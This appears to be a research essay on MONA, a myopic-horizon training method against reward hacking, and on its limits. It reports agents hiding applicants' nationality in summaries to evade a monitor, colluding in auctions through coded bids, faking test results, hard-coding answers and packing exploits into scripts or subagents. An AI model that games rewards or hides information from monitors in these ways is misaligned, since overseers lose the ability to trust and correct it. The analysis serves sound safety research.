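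The loan environment tests whether the agent learns to hide information from a monitor. The researchers generated applications and labelled each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if it didn't. They then flipped 30% of the labels at random, and made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. As a result, nationality predicts the label perfectly, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time.

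A frozen copy of Gemini penalizes any reference to nationality in the model's summary. The decision, which the model bases on that summary alone, earns +1 for matching the label and −1 otherwise. Without nationality, the best possible average is

$$0.7 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot (-1) = 0.4$$

so a score well above 0.4 means that information about nationality is getting through.

In five runs with each method, MONA scored close to 0.4 and ordinary RL scored well above that. The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 for both methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities. The reward under ordinary RL fell sharply, while MONA's hardly changed.

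One application, for example, came from a teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113. The summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low when the applicant was Welsh, but stressed how little disposable income was left when the same applicant was English. Both versions are acceptable to the monitor, so here too the agent gave up almost no reward by setting up the exploit, and MONA worked by not rewarding the setup.

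A variant of this experiment shows how a designer can undo the protection by accident. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the episode and used the reward for its decision as the approval, in place of a language model's rating of the summary. The agent still had a nominal horizon of one step ($k=1$), but it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality, because the approval for the first step now included a reward from the second. A designer who counts only the rewards in the training objective would miss the one included in the approval.

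Both environments have only two steps, so there are no intermediate horizons to test. Farquhar and colleagues explain in their blog post that they could have trained language models on longer episodes, but that it was too hard to design environments where the hacking would be easy to see.

The researchers tried one longer environment, in which two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a price limit for each auction and earned the difference between its limit and the price it paid. Each was guaranteed to have the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions. The researchers expected agents trained with ordinary RL to discover that they could let whoever had the higher limit win for about a penny. They expected agents trained with MONA, which learned from one auction at a time, to bid normally.

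Some agents tried to collude by telling each other their limits openly, while others used their opening bids as a code, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. These attempts produced spikes in reward, but ordinary RL never settled on any of them, and the agents ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the learning setup, in which two agents changed at once and episodes were much longer. Ordinary RL therefore produced no stable exploit for the shorter horizon to prevent.

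## The objection that exploits longer than k can still be learned

The blocking condition removes the payoff as a reason to start a long exploit, but an agent may still start one for another reason. Once the remaining length is down to $k$, training rewards the agent for finishing it.

### Setups that pay for themselves

Suppose a coding agent maintains a program and its tests, and training uses $k=1$. The agent gets a small reward for each change that makes the tests run faster, and a larger one for delivering a feature with all the tests passing.

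| Step | Action | Reward | Reward for honest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store the test results, so that tests needn't run again if the program hasn't changed | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Stop checking whether the program has changed | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Deliver a large feature that doesn't work, while the stored results still show every test passing | 3 | 1 |

An agent with a one-step horizon can still learn this exploit, even though $L=3$ exceeds the horizon. The condition also requires the setup to lower immediate reward, but here $c$ is −0.2 at the first step, so that step raises it. Training reinforces steps 1 and 2 because each speeds up the tests. The agent is then one step from the payoff, which even a fully myopic agent has a reason to take.

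Farquhar and colleagues concede in an appendix that an agent that looks a few steps ahead can still find a longer exploit if the setup happens to earn a high reward within those steps. They therefore cannot straightforwardly prove that myopic optimization rules out a certain class of reward hacks. They argue, however, that stumbling on an exploit is much less dangerous than searching for one. They think long exploits that look good but aren't are hard to find in the real world, and that a myopic agent is very unlikely to find and use one without explicit planning.

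The example partly supports this reply, because the size of the payoff still doesn't affect the first two steps. The agent also doesn't favor changes that lead to an exploit over equally fast changes that don't. Suppose that $m$ particular actions are necessary before the payoff comes within the horizon, and that each has an independent chance $p$ of being the most rewarded action at the time. The chance that this holds for all $m$ actions is $p^m$, which is one in a thousand when $p = 0.1$ and $m = 3$.

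This is less reassuring if there are many possible exploits. An environment with 5,000 exploits of this kind would still contain about five whose setup actions are all rewarded. The chances of each action being rewarded are also unlikely to be independent. In the example, a single preference for fast tests rewards both setup actions, and an agent that has learned to cut one check to save time will probably cut others. A longer horizon makes these exploits more likely to be learned, because fewer steps have to happen by luck.

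Random exploration is less of a worry. If the setup reduces reward, training discourages it whenever the agent tries it by chance, whereas a setup that earns reward itself becomes more common with training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism in a toy setting by training a simple policy with GRPO. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but the researchers made a second trait correlate with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, its frequency couldn't change. A setup action can spread in the same way if it tends to accompany reward inside the window.

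Under MONA, an overseer who realizes that old test results might hide a broken program could interrupt the chain by lowering the approval for step 2 by more than 0.1. But this requires the overseer to notice the danger, which the horizon was supposed to make unnecessary. When a setup earns enough immediate reward to be learned on its own, MONA therefore loses much of its advantage over ordinary oversight, although the overseer still has the easier job of judging one step at a time.

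### When a shorter horizon is worse

The same appendix contains the decision problem in which a two-step horizon does worse than a one-step horizon, with a return of −91 instead of 91. The agent's only real choice is whether to go up or down from the first state. After that, every action leads to the same next state. The rewards below reproduce those results, and the last three columns show the credit each choice receives.

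| Choice | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −10 | 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Down | −1 | 10 | −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

At $k=1$ the agent goes up, because 1 is more than −1. At $k=2$ it goes down, because it counts the second reward but not the third. At $k=3$ it goes up again. Farquhar and colleagues call the myopic agent lucky because its best short-term choice also happens to be best in the long term. Only optimizing over the full episode is certain to give the highest total.

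A designer who shortens the horizon as a precaution can therefore introduce an exploit. Suppose the reward of 100 is undeserved, so that going up is the first step of an exploit with $L=3$. Neither $k=1$ nor $k=2$ reaches the payoff, but the agent avoids the exploit at $k=2$ and enters it at $k=1$. This happens because the setup cost $c$ depends on the horizon. Going up earns 2 more than going down over one step, but 18 less over two.

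Such reversals happen only when rewards change sign in a particular order, and they may be rare. In Camera Dropbox, hacking generally became more common as the horizon grew. Still, a designer who finds no hacking at one horizon can't conclude that every shorter horizon is safe.

### Approval that already includes the payoff

The overseer's approval can also reinforce the first step because of a distant reward, as it did in the loan task when approval came from a frozen model's decision. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this design removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but not its incentive to coordinate with the frozen model.

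If the approval for each step includes the rewards of the following $m$ steps, then training with a horizon of $k$ credits an action with the rewards of up to $k+m$ steps, counting the current one. In the loan task $k$ and $m$ are both 1, so training credits an action with the rewards of two steps, which is the length of the exploit. If the frozen model plays out the whole episode, training credits an action with rewards through the end of the episode, whatever $k$ is. Including these later rewards only helps the trained model learn exploits that the frozen model would complete.

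Farquhar and colleagues discuss several other designs in which outcomes affect approval. The overseer could finish the task in a simulator and base approval on the result. This rules out exploits that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent can still gain by nudging the overseer into completing one without realizing it. Alternatively, the agent could finish the task in the simulator. With a perfect simulator, its incentives would be much like those of ordinary RL. With an imperfect one, it would at least gain nothing from features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

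Forecasts can cause the same trouble without anyone observing an outcome. Suppose the landowner asks an expert how much the gardener's work in March will add to earnings in May, and pays that amount as approval. The expert sees the dandelion seed and correctly predicts an extra 80 euros. Sowing it then earns the gardener 5 + 80 = 85 euros in March, compared with 20 for honest work, so even a fully myopic gardener will do it. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that prediction market traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designers wouldn't want it.

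The remedy is for the overseer to approve an action only after understanding why it will help. A landowner who learned that the extra 80 euros would come from dandelions would refuse to pay. This works as long as the explanation includes the objectionable part and the overseer recognizes it as objectionable. Requiring this understanding becomes harder as agents become more capable, because an overseer who can't follow the agent's best ideas will be tempted to rely on a forecaster who can. But the designers at least control what the approval depends on and can check for this problem before training starts, whereas they don't control which setups happen to earn enough reward on their own to be learned.

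### Plans that the model brings with it

In the cases so far, the reward for the first setup action comes from somewhere in the training signal, but a language model also has habits from pretraining and earlier rounds of training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes RL's incentive for long exploits but doesn't guarantee that the model won't carry them out. If developers have given the model a "character", it may pursue exploits that RL doesn't directly encourage. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of myopic optimization and drew attention to the risk that a model learns to do its own optimizing.

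Training with a short horizon doesn't necessarily produce a model that thinks only a short way ahead. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and suppose that it is the only reward and $k=1$. Now define a different reward, which depends on the next state $s'$ as well:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Ordinary RL on $R$, with no limit on the horizon, has the same best policy as fully myopic training on $M$. If predicting the overseer's approval requires thinking carefully about consequences years away, both methods favour a model that can do so.

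The second term of the formula subtracts the best approval available in the next state, so the myopic agent gains nothing by moving to a state where approval is easy to get. The agent may well understand how to set up an exploit, but training doesn't reward it for doing so. Whether it has some other motive remains an open question.

One candidate is a general tendency to seek reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn a high reward and does it, which may mean behaving honestly because a grader would catch it cheating. Conversely, a game-playing agent that drives its boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without a concept of reward.

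*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measured reward-seeking in checkpoints from the RL training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on one of two versions of a set of synthetic documents. One version described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

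| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to hack its rewards raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

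The result did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One possible reason is how varied the training was. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even if it starts out rare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests this is because a way of thinking that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures, which should eventually let researchers test these explanations.

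None of this work varied the optimization horizon, so its relevance to long exploits is indirect. A model that learned to seek reward under ordinary RL and was then trained at $k=1$ might still start a long exploit because it expects reward at the end. But a model that learned to seek reward at $k=1$ from the start might seek only the reward for its current action. It would then have no more reason to start a long exploit than the myopic gardener has to sow dandelions. Højmark and colleagues show that models can become sensitive to what a grader rewards, but they don't show how far ahead such models seek reward.

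Non-myopic approval may itself encourage long-term goals. In the report *Scheming AIs*, philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. MONA fits this case fairly well, since it rewards single steps according to how useful they look for the future. The hope is that the model learns to want what the overseer would approve of, but training at $k=1$ can't by itself distinguish this from a long-term goal that leads to the same steps.

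### Whether short-horizon training removes old habits

A bounded horizon might also remove a tendency to exploit that the agent had before training. If the setup reduces reward inside the window, training penalizes the agent every time it begins the exploit, wherever the tendency came from.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox. MONA could prevent hacks there by steering the agent's exploration away from them or by not reinforcing the ones it tries. To isolate the second effect, they started PPO training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned to push in a single box, in about as many training steps as it took to learn this from scratch. They ran three trials and plotted the best, but report that all three looked similar.

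This is good evidence that the incentives work even on an agent that already uses the exploit, but the conditions were favourable. The approval was perfect, so the agent got a clear signal for the right move at every step. The agent also used the exploit constantly, which gave training many chances to correct it, and its network was far too small to reason about whether it was in training.

A language model's habit can survive training because the model never tries the alternative. In one run of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summary. The reward was immediate, so any horizon would have included it. Yet the agent under ordinary RL still avoided mentioning nationality openly and conveyed it through the summary's tone, as before. The researchers think the model was already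 disinclined to mention nationality before training, and that this affected what it explored. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which a model's starting point affects what RL strengthens. The reluctance in the loan task was harmless, but a harmful habit could survive for the same reason.

A reward-seeking model poses a further difficulty. Højmark and colleagues argue that if it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it behaves just like a well-intentioned model during training, so training has nothing to penalize. If it does get caught, it may learn what the grader rewards in that situation and keep the same motive. Redwood Research gives a reason for hope about models that seek reward only to serve a hidden long-term goal. Training never requires the extra reasoning that connects the two, so that reasoning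 might fade. The same could happen to a habit of planning exploits longer than $k$, although the ability to plan would still help the model win approval.

The gridworld result therefore applies best to habits that appear often during training and reduce reward when they do. A model that attempts a long exploit only after deployment loses no reward for it during training, so shortening the horizon does not directly make the exploit less likely.

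## The objection that exploits can be carried out in fewer steps

An agent that never starts an exploit longer than $k$ steps may still find a way to achieve the same effect in $k$ steps or fewer. *Compression* means carrying out an exploit, or a variant with the same effect, in fewer steps. The blocking condition compares $k$ with $L$, so it does not prevent compression, which can lower $L$ while $k$ stays the same.

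### Length depends on the agent as well as the environment

The dandelion scheme takes three months because the seed needs time to grow. A richer gardener could buy fully grown dandelions from a nursery in May, plant them in the morning and pull them up in the afternoon. The landowner's payment rules are the same, but the scheme now has $L=1$. Even a fully myopic gardener will do it if the plants cost less than the weeding earns.

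So $L$ depends on the agent, the environment and the step size. The environment determines what has to happen between the setup and the payoff, and the step size determines how much the agent can do before it gets a response. Within those limits, the length depends on what the agent knows and what it can access. A designer who finds that one model's shortest exploit takes ten steps can't assume the same of its successor, or even of the same model with a new tool.

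### Larger steps

Suppose an exploit consists of $n$ low-level operations, such as mouse clicks, and one step holds at most $m$ of them. Then

$$L \ge \left\lceil \frac{n}{m} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Thirty operations need 30 steps at $m=1$ but can fit into 2 at $m=15$. At the hundred or so clicks per step that Shah suggests for computer-use agents, all thirty fit into one step, and no horizon rules the exploit out.

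A horizon of $k$ steps with $m$ operations each allows $km$ operations, so doubling the step size allows as many operations as doubling the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues likewise treat a smaller step as the counterpart of a shorter horizon. But the two aren't fully interchangeable, because a larger step gives the agent fewer chances to react for the same number of operations. With $k=30$ and $m=1$ it can react after every click, whereas with $k=2$ and $m=15$ it can react only once before the payoff.

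Camera Dropbox shows how quickly larger steps use up a safety margin. In the layout with the boxes side by side, the honest solution takes four moves and the quickest exploit takes twelve. Suppose the agent had to commit to several moves at once, instead of one, and received its rewards at the end of each batch:

| Moves per step | Length of honest solution | Length of quickest exploit | Horizons that allow only the honest solution |
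|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 to 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | none |

The honest solution can't take less than one step. Once it gets there, larger batches only bring the exploit closer.

Developers are making steps larger for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. In the simplest design, a language-model agent makes one tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next. Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling* describes an alternative in which Claude writes a script that makes many calls. Checking the expenses of 20 employees would otherwise take 20 separate turns, but one script can look up all of them and return only those who overspent. The script can contain loops and conditions, and the model sees only the final output.

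Coding agents have similar options. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of their source code, describes one agent with a batch tool that groups several operations, and another whose only tool is a command line.

In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write scripts of this kind and compared it with the same model trained to make one call at a time. The one-at-a-time version averaged about 27 tool operations in 27 calls, while the script-writing version averaged 48 operations in 21 calls. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for simulated robots controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each script carried out 2.1 physical operations on average, compared with 0.65 per turn when the model called its tools directly. On tasks that both versions solved, scripts reduced the average number of turns from 17.0 to 8.7.

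These factors of two or three are averages, but the minimum setup length depends on the largest step the agent can take. A script with a loop can repeat an operation thousands of times, and Du and colleagues let a single script run for up to ten hours. For an agent that can run such scripts, $m$ has no useful upper limit, so the formula above gives a minimum setup length of 1 for almost any exploit.

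A short horizon may even encourage a model to compress exploits into fewer steps. Ordinary RL without a discount gives an exploit the same total reward whether it takes two steps or twenty. Training at $k=1$ reinforces only the version that earns its reward within a single step, so if the model can choose how much to do in each step, training can favor fitting the whole exploit into one. The MONA experiments couldn't have shown this, because the researchers fixed in advance what each step contained.

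### Helpers and shorter variants

An agent can also start something that finishes the exploit for it, such as a background program or a second agent. The agent then takes fewer actions, but this doesn't necessarily reduce $L$, which counts every step up to the payoff, including idle ones. If the background program runs for as long as twenty of the agent's steps, the reward still comes twenty steps later. A helper reduces $L$ only if it works faster than the agent would have, or if the agent can wait for it within a single step, which is easy when one tool call may last for hours.

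When the main agent hands work to a second agent, the helper's hundred steps may appear as a single step to the main agent. Du and colleagues note that handing work to subagents makes the process less transparent and harder to intervene in partway through.

The nursery dandelions are a different case because the gardener replaces the original scheme with a shorter one instead of speeding it up. In Test-driven Development, the agent sometimes made this kind of replacement by writing a chain of if-else statements, which leaves the tests alone. In the second step, the model can see every test and its expected answer, so it writes a program that recognizes each test input and returns the answer. The setup and the reward fall within the same step, so $L=1$ and MONA gives the model full credit.

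The minimum setup length in this environment is therefore 1, and no horizon is short enough to exclude every exploit. Yet the agents trained with MONA wrote better programs than those trained with ordinary RL, perhaps partly because a penalty on code length lowered the reward for hard-coding. The reward for a program is the share of tests it passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. On the list-sorting problem, a program that calls Python's built-in sorting function has about 40 characters and earns about 0.92. A hard-coded program with ten branches of about 40 characters each would earn only about 0.16.

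That deterrent is weaker on harder problems. Farquhar and colleagues give the penalty for typical answers as 0.2 to 1.0, which corresponds to 100 to 500 characters. A ten-branch program falls within that range, so its penalty may be no larger than that of a long honest solution. Some of the agents' tests also had wrong expected answers, and the ten-branch program passes these while a correct program fails them. An environment's minimum setup length therefore isn't enough to predict what an agent will learn, because that also depends on how the reward for the shortest exploit compares with the reward for honest work.

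### Coordination in the loan task

The loan task also produced two variants of an exploit. To measure how much the agent's success depended on coordination between its summary and its decision, Farquhar and colleagues compared its reward with that of a frozen copy of the original model deciding from the same summaries. They call the result the *learned decision advantage*:

$$D = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

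Here $R_{\text{agent}}$ is the trained agent's reward and $R_{\text{frozen}}$ is the frozen model's. For example, if the agent scored 0.9 and the frozen model 0.8, $D$ would be about 0.11, and almost any reader of the summary would make the profitable decision. If the frozen model scored 0.45, $D$ would be 0.5, and half of the reward would depend on the agent reading its own summary.

Under ordinary RL, $D$ started low and gradually rose. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent first exploited how the original model already reacted to summaries, which required little coordination. It later found a more effective version of the exploit, in which it got better at recovering the nationality from its own summaries while the frozen model got worse at using them.

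A high value of $D$ isn't evidence of an exploit by itself. Under MONA it was about 50%, because the agent wrote neutral summaries and then learned to make good decisions from them. Ordinary RL reached a similar value by the end of training. The sign of a private code under ordinary RL is that the frozen model's performance fell as the agent improved, in a task where the agent was already scoring higher than it could have without the nationality.

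Both versions have $L=2$, but the early version is easier to shorten because the agent doesn't have to make the decision itself. If a frozen model makes the decision and the agent is rewarded immediately, the exploit takes one step, as it did when Farquhar and colleagues used a frozen model's decision as approval. The later version would lose some of its reward this way because the frozen model can't read the summaries as well as the agent can.

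The agent first learned the version that needed little coordination, perhaps because it could improve its summaries without also having to learn how to read them. It then moved toward more coordination. Ordinary RL doesn't inherently favor the version that is easier to compress into fewer steps, but a designer who uses a short optimization horizon has to worry about that version most.

### Overseeing a compressed exploit

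The main reply to this objection is that compressing an exploit lets the overseer judge it directly. Each action in a thirty-step scheme can look harmless. If the agent compresses the scheme into one step, the setup and the payoff are parts of the same action, and the overseer approves or rejects them together. The landowner might see nothing wrong with a gardener scattering seed in March, but would probably object to one who planted dandelions in the morning and charged for removing them in the afternoon.

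Farquhar and colleagues call this a pragmatic argument. It requires designers to shrink each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. They also want each step to be too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable damage. This may still allow long steps for a weak agent, but they expect that it may severely restrict a strongly superhuman one, and they don't know how severely.

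Whether the reply succeeds depends on how hard a single action is to evaluate. A click is easy to evaluate, but a script may not be. In the study by Du and colleagues, scripts that combined the results of several calls averaged about 45 lines, and about 75 when the task was to manage code repositories. A script with ten independent either-or conditions has 1,024 possible paths. An overseer who reads only the code has to consider all of them, including any the agent added for rare occasions.

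However, the overseer can examine more than the code. In Anthropic's system, the script pauses whenever it calls one of the developer's own tools, and the developer's software supplies the result. The developer can therefore record every such call, even though the model sees only the final output. An overseer with this record could check which path the script took. This shouldn't create an incentive for longer exploits, because everything in the record happened within the current step.

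Developers can also forbid some forms of compression. Anthropic doesn't let scripts call its tools for operating a computer or a browser, and developers can stop scripts from calling their own tools too. If the model is limited to one direct call per turn, an exploit that needs thirty calls to such a tool still takes thirty steps.

Small steps lower performance and use more tokens, though. Si and colleagues raised the success rate of their robots from 63.1% to 71.7% by letting the model write scripts, and on tasks that both versions solved, the model read 65% fewer tokens. Du and colleagues raised accuracy from 20.9% to 33.3%. Anthropic reports that scripts cut the number of input tokens it billed by about 38% in a test with 75 tools, without reducing accuracy. A developer who keeps steps small gives up these gains on every run to protect against an exploit that may never appear, so most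 developers probably won't do it without a strong reason.

The reply also leaves the overseer with all the difficulties of ordinary oversight. An exploit compressed into fewer steps is easier to catch only if the overseer would recognize it after seeing all of it, and the bounded horizon was supposed to make that recognition unnecessary.

### Exploits that need feedback

There is a limit to compression that a larger step can't remove. It follows from the definition of a step, although this is an inference and not a result that Farquhar and colleagues state. A step ends when the environment gives a response that the agent can react to, so the earliest possible reaction comes in the next step. If an exploit requires the agent to react to $f$ responses in succession, each reaction needs a new step, and one more step has to come before the first response:

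$$L \ge f + 1$$

Together with the earlier formula, this gives

$$L \ge \max\left(\left\lceil \frac{n}{m} \right\rceil,\; f+1\right)$$

Suppose an exploit consists of 30 operations and the agent has to adapt to what it sees four times along the way. At $m=1$, the exploit takes at least 30 steps. At $m=15$, the first formula gives a minimum of 2 steps, but the second gives a minimum of 5, however large the steps become. The second formula offers no such protection against the exploit in Camera Dropbox, where $f=0$ because the gridworld is completely predictable and an agent that knows the rules could plan all twelve moves in advance.

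The limit holds only for responses that the agent can neither predict nor handle within a single action. An agent that predicts each response correctly with probability $p$ could act on all $f$ predictions at once and succeed with probability $p^f$. For ten responses, that is about 35% at $p=0.9$ and about one in a thousand at $p=0.5$. An agent that predicts better can carry out exploits in fewer steps, which is another reason $L$ depends on the agent.

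An exploit that is unlikely to succeed may still be worth attempting if the payoff is large. In the five-step example, the agent gave up 0.4 in reward during setup, and the larger version of the payoff was 3,000. If the agent could attempt the exploit in one step with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the attempt would yield about 3 on average, far more than the reward it gives up. The size of the payoff doesn't matter when the payoff lies beyond the horizon, but it does matter when the agent has some chance of reaching it within the horizon. The agent would still have to discover the one-step exploit, and it would probably fail hundreds of times before its first success. Each failure would lose it reward and give the overseer another chance to notice.

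Scripts can also handle responses for the agent. In the robot study, 19% of scripts made one action depend on the result of an earlier one, for example by attempting a grasp only if the arm had reached the object. Another 8% retried failed actions. Responses handled by a script don't count toward $f$, because the model never needs to see them.

But the model has to know in advance what kinds of response are possible and how to handle each. Du and colleagues instructed their model to combine calls when the sequence was predictable, and to make them one at a time when the next step depended on interpreting the previous result. Anthropic similarly says that scripts don't help when each call depends on the model's reasoning about the last one. In a test of customer-service tasks where the model made only one or two calls per turn, scripts left the scores unchanged and raised the cost by about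 8%.

Agents that work in the physical world seem to need frequent feedback. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design that allows exactly one tool call per turn, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. Even with scripts available, GPT-6 Astra took a single action and then looked at the result in 35% of those that Si and colleagues counted.

They also used ordinary RL to train a much smaller model to control the robots. Before training, it typically wrote nine scripts in a row without waiting to see what the first had done. After training, it wrote one at a time and read the result, and its success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 18.8% to 44.1%. The researchers did not reward smaller steps. The model apparently learned to take them because it did better when it could react.

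All of this evidence comes from honest tasks. Exploits in unpredictable environments probably need feedback too, particularly if they depend on how people respond, but these studies did not measure that. The argument also gives the least protection in the environments where software agents do much of their work, because a program usually responds to the same command in the same way, and an agent that has seen the response before can write a script to deal with it.

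Subagents could remove the limit almost entirely. Unlike a script, a capable subagent can interpret a response its author didn't foresee and change the plan. If the subagent's whole run counts as one step of the main agent, $f$ drops to zero for any exploit the subagent can finish. Designers can prevent this by counting each of the subagent's turns as a separate step and judging it separately. The definition already requires this when the subagent is a copy of the model in training, since the policy can then react to every response the subagent receives. When the subagent is a different model, the definition leaves the choice to the designers.

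## How the length distribution of exploits can be estimated

A designer who wants to keep $k$ below the minimum setup length has to estimate that length for a particular agent and step size. But if an environment has even one single-step exploit, the minimum is 1, and the designer also needs to know how many of the other exploits a short horizon would discourage and how much harm those exploits would do.

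Let $F(k)$ be the share of exploits that take at most $k$ steps. The minimum setup length is the smallest $k$ for which $F(k)$ is greater than zero. If exploit $e$ has length $L_e$ and would cause harm $h_e$, the harm-weighted share is

$$F_h(k) = \frac{\sum_{e:\,L_e \le k} h_e}{\sum_e h_e}$$

Suppose an environment offers nine single-step exploits that would each cost the developer 10 euros, and one twelve-step exploit that would cost 1,000 euros. At $k=11$, $F$ is 90% but $F_h$ is about 8%. The horizon leaves the incentive for nine of the ten exploits in place but removes it for the one that accounts for most of the harm. Harm figures like these will usually be guesses.

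Both shares depend on what counts as one exploit, since an agent can rig the same test in many slightly different ways. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheating on agent benchmarks, counts repeated attempts through one channel as a single exploit and independent routes as separate ones. A different counting rule would change the shares but not the minimum setup length.

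### Labelling and replaying recorded exploits

The most direct method is to take recordings of agents that cheated and mark where the setup begins and where the reward arrives. Zheng and colleagues did most of this for 419 exploits by language-model agents. Their annotators marked the preparation, the first attempt, the first success and the outcome, and three people reviewed each record independently. If the preparation starts at step 12 and the reward arrives at step 40, the recorded length is 29 steps.

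The number of suspicious actions in a run can be much smaller than $L$, so counting them doesn't measure it. In HackBench, a set of recordings from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the hack typically accounts for 0.6% of the commands in a run. That would be three commands in a run of 500, but if the first comes at command 100 and the reward comes at the end, $L$ is 401.

Labelling errors also matter more here than in ordinary detection, because the measured length depends on the earliest label. One false alarm near the start of a run can make a two-step exploit look a hundred steps long. An AI judge labelled the data for *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) and reached an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. That may be accurate enough for finding hacks, but it could still produce many wrong lengths.

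*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a way to locate a hack automatically by deleting each action from the record of a run and measuring how much a detector's score changes. About 54% of the total change came from actions in the first fifth of the run. But this method measures which actions influence the detector, not necessarily which ones the exploit needs. For example, agents often begin by inspecting the tests, and a detector may react to that even if the exploit would have worked without it.

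Researchers can test whether an exploit needs a step by removing that step and replaying the rest. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary tasks. Its program goes through the steps of a successful run in order. For each step, it removes the step and any later actions that are impossible without it, then executes what remains. If the task still succeeds, the step is redundant and stays out while the program tests the next one. Otherwise, the program labels the step necessary.

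If a shortened exploit still earns the reward when replayed, the minimum setup length can't be greater than its length. A failed replay doesn't prove that the removed step was necessary. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. Removing only the return makes the task fail, although the whole detour was unnecessary. Their program handles this case because it removes the trip to the bathroom first. But suppose an exploit works only when a counter is unchanged, and the agent adds 1 to the counter and later subtracts 1. Removing either action alone breaks the exploit, so the program would wrongly label both necessary.

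Steps that only gather information are even harder to test. Suppose an agent reads the hidden answers at step 3 and submits them at step 10. If step 3 is removed, the replay still succeeds because the recorded submission already contains the correct answers. The resulting length would be right for an agent that already knew the answers, but too short for this one. Wen and colleagues therefore count all such steps as necessary without testing them, which can overestimate the length.

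Another option is to change one action and let the agent continue from there. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a version of this for diagnosing failed runs. The software repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen point, checks that the environment's responses match the recorded ones, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. As a control, it also replays the original action and lets the agent continue, because the agent might behave differently the second time even without the change.

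This works less well the more steps the agent has left to take. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first choice from its list of options and ran it again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time. If an exploit disappears after a change like this, the agent may have needed the missing step, or it may have taken a different path. The replay may also fail to match the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that two existing systems, Causal Agent Replay and REFLECT, come without any measurement of how close that match is.

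### Training at successive horizons

A second method is to train separate agents at $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and note the smallest $k$ at which hacking appears. The Camera Dropbox experiments did this with value iteration, which always finds a profitable exploit if one exists within its horizon, though an agent that learns from experience can miss it.

The method can err in both directions. An agent that hacks at some $k$ may be using an exploit longer than $k$ steps, which it can learn if the setup earns reward by itself. If the agent doesn't hack, an exploit of $k$ steps or fewer may still exist. Honest work may earn more reward, training may end before the agent finds the exploit, or the agent may be failing at everything, like most of those that Heath trained with learned approval. If each run with a long enough horizon has a 30% chance of finding the exploit, five runs will all miss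 it with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%, and the researchers will overestimate the exploit's length.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a simulator to predict when hacking will appear in training, which might seem to offer a way to estimate the distribution of exploit lengths with less compute. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training update at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. For each training problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it or does neither. It repeatedly samples attempts and adjusts these probabilities using rules fitted to real training runs, including how much a hack on one problem encourages hacks on others.

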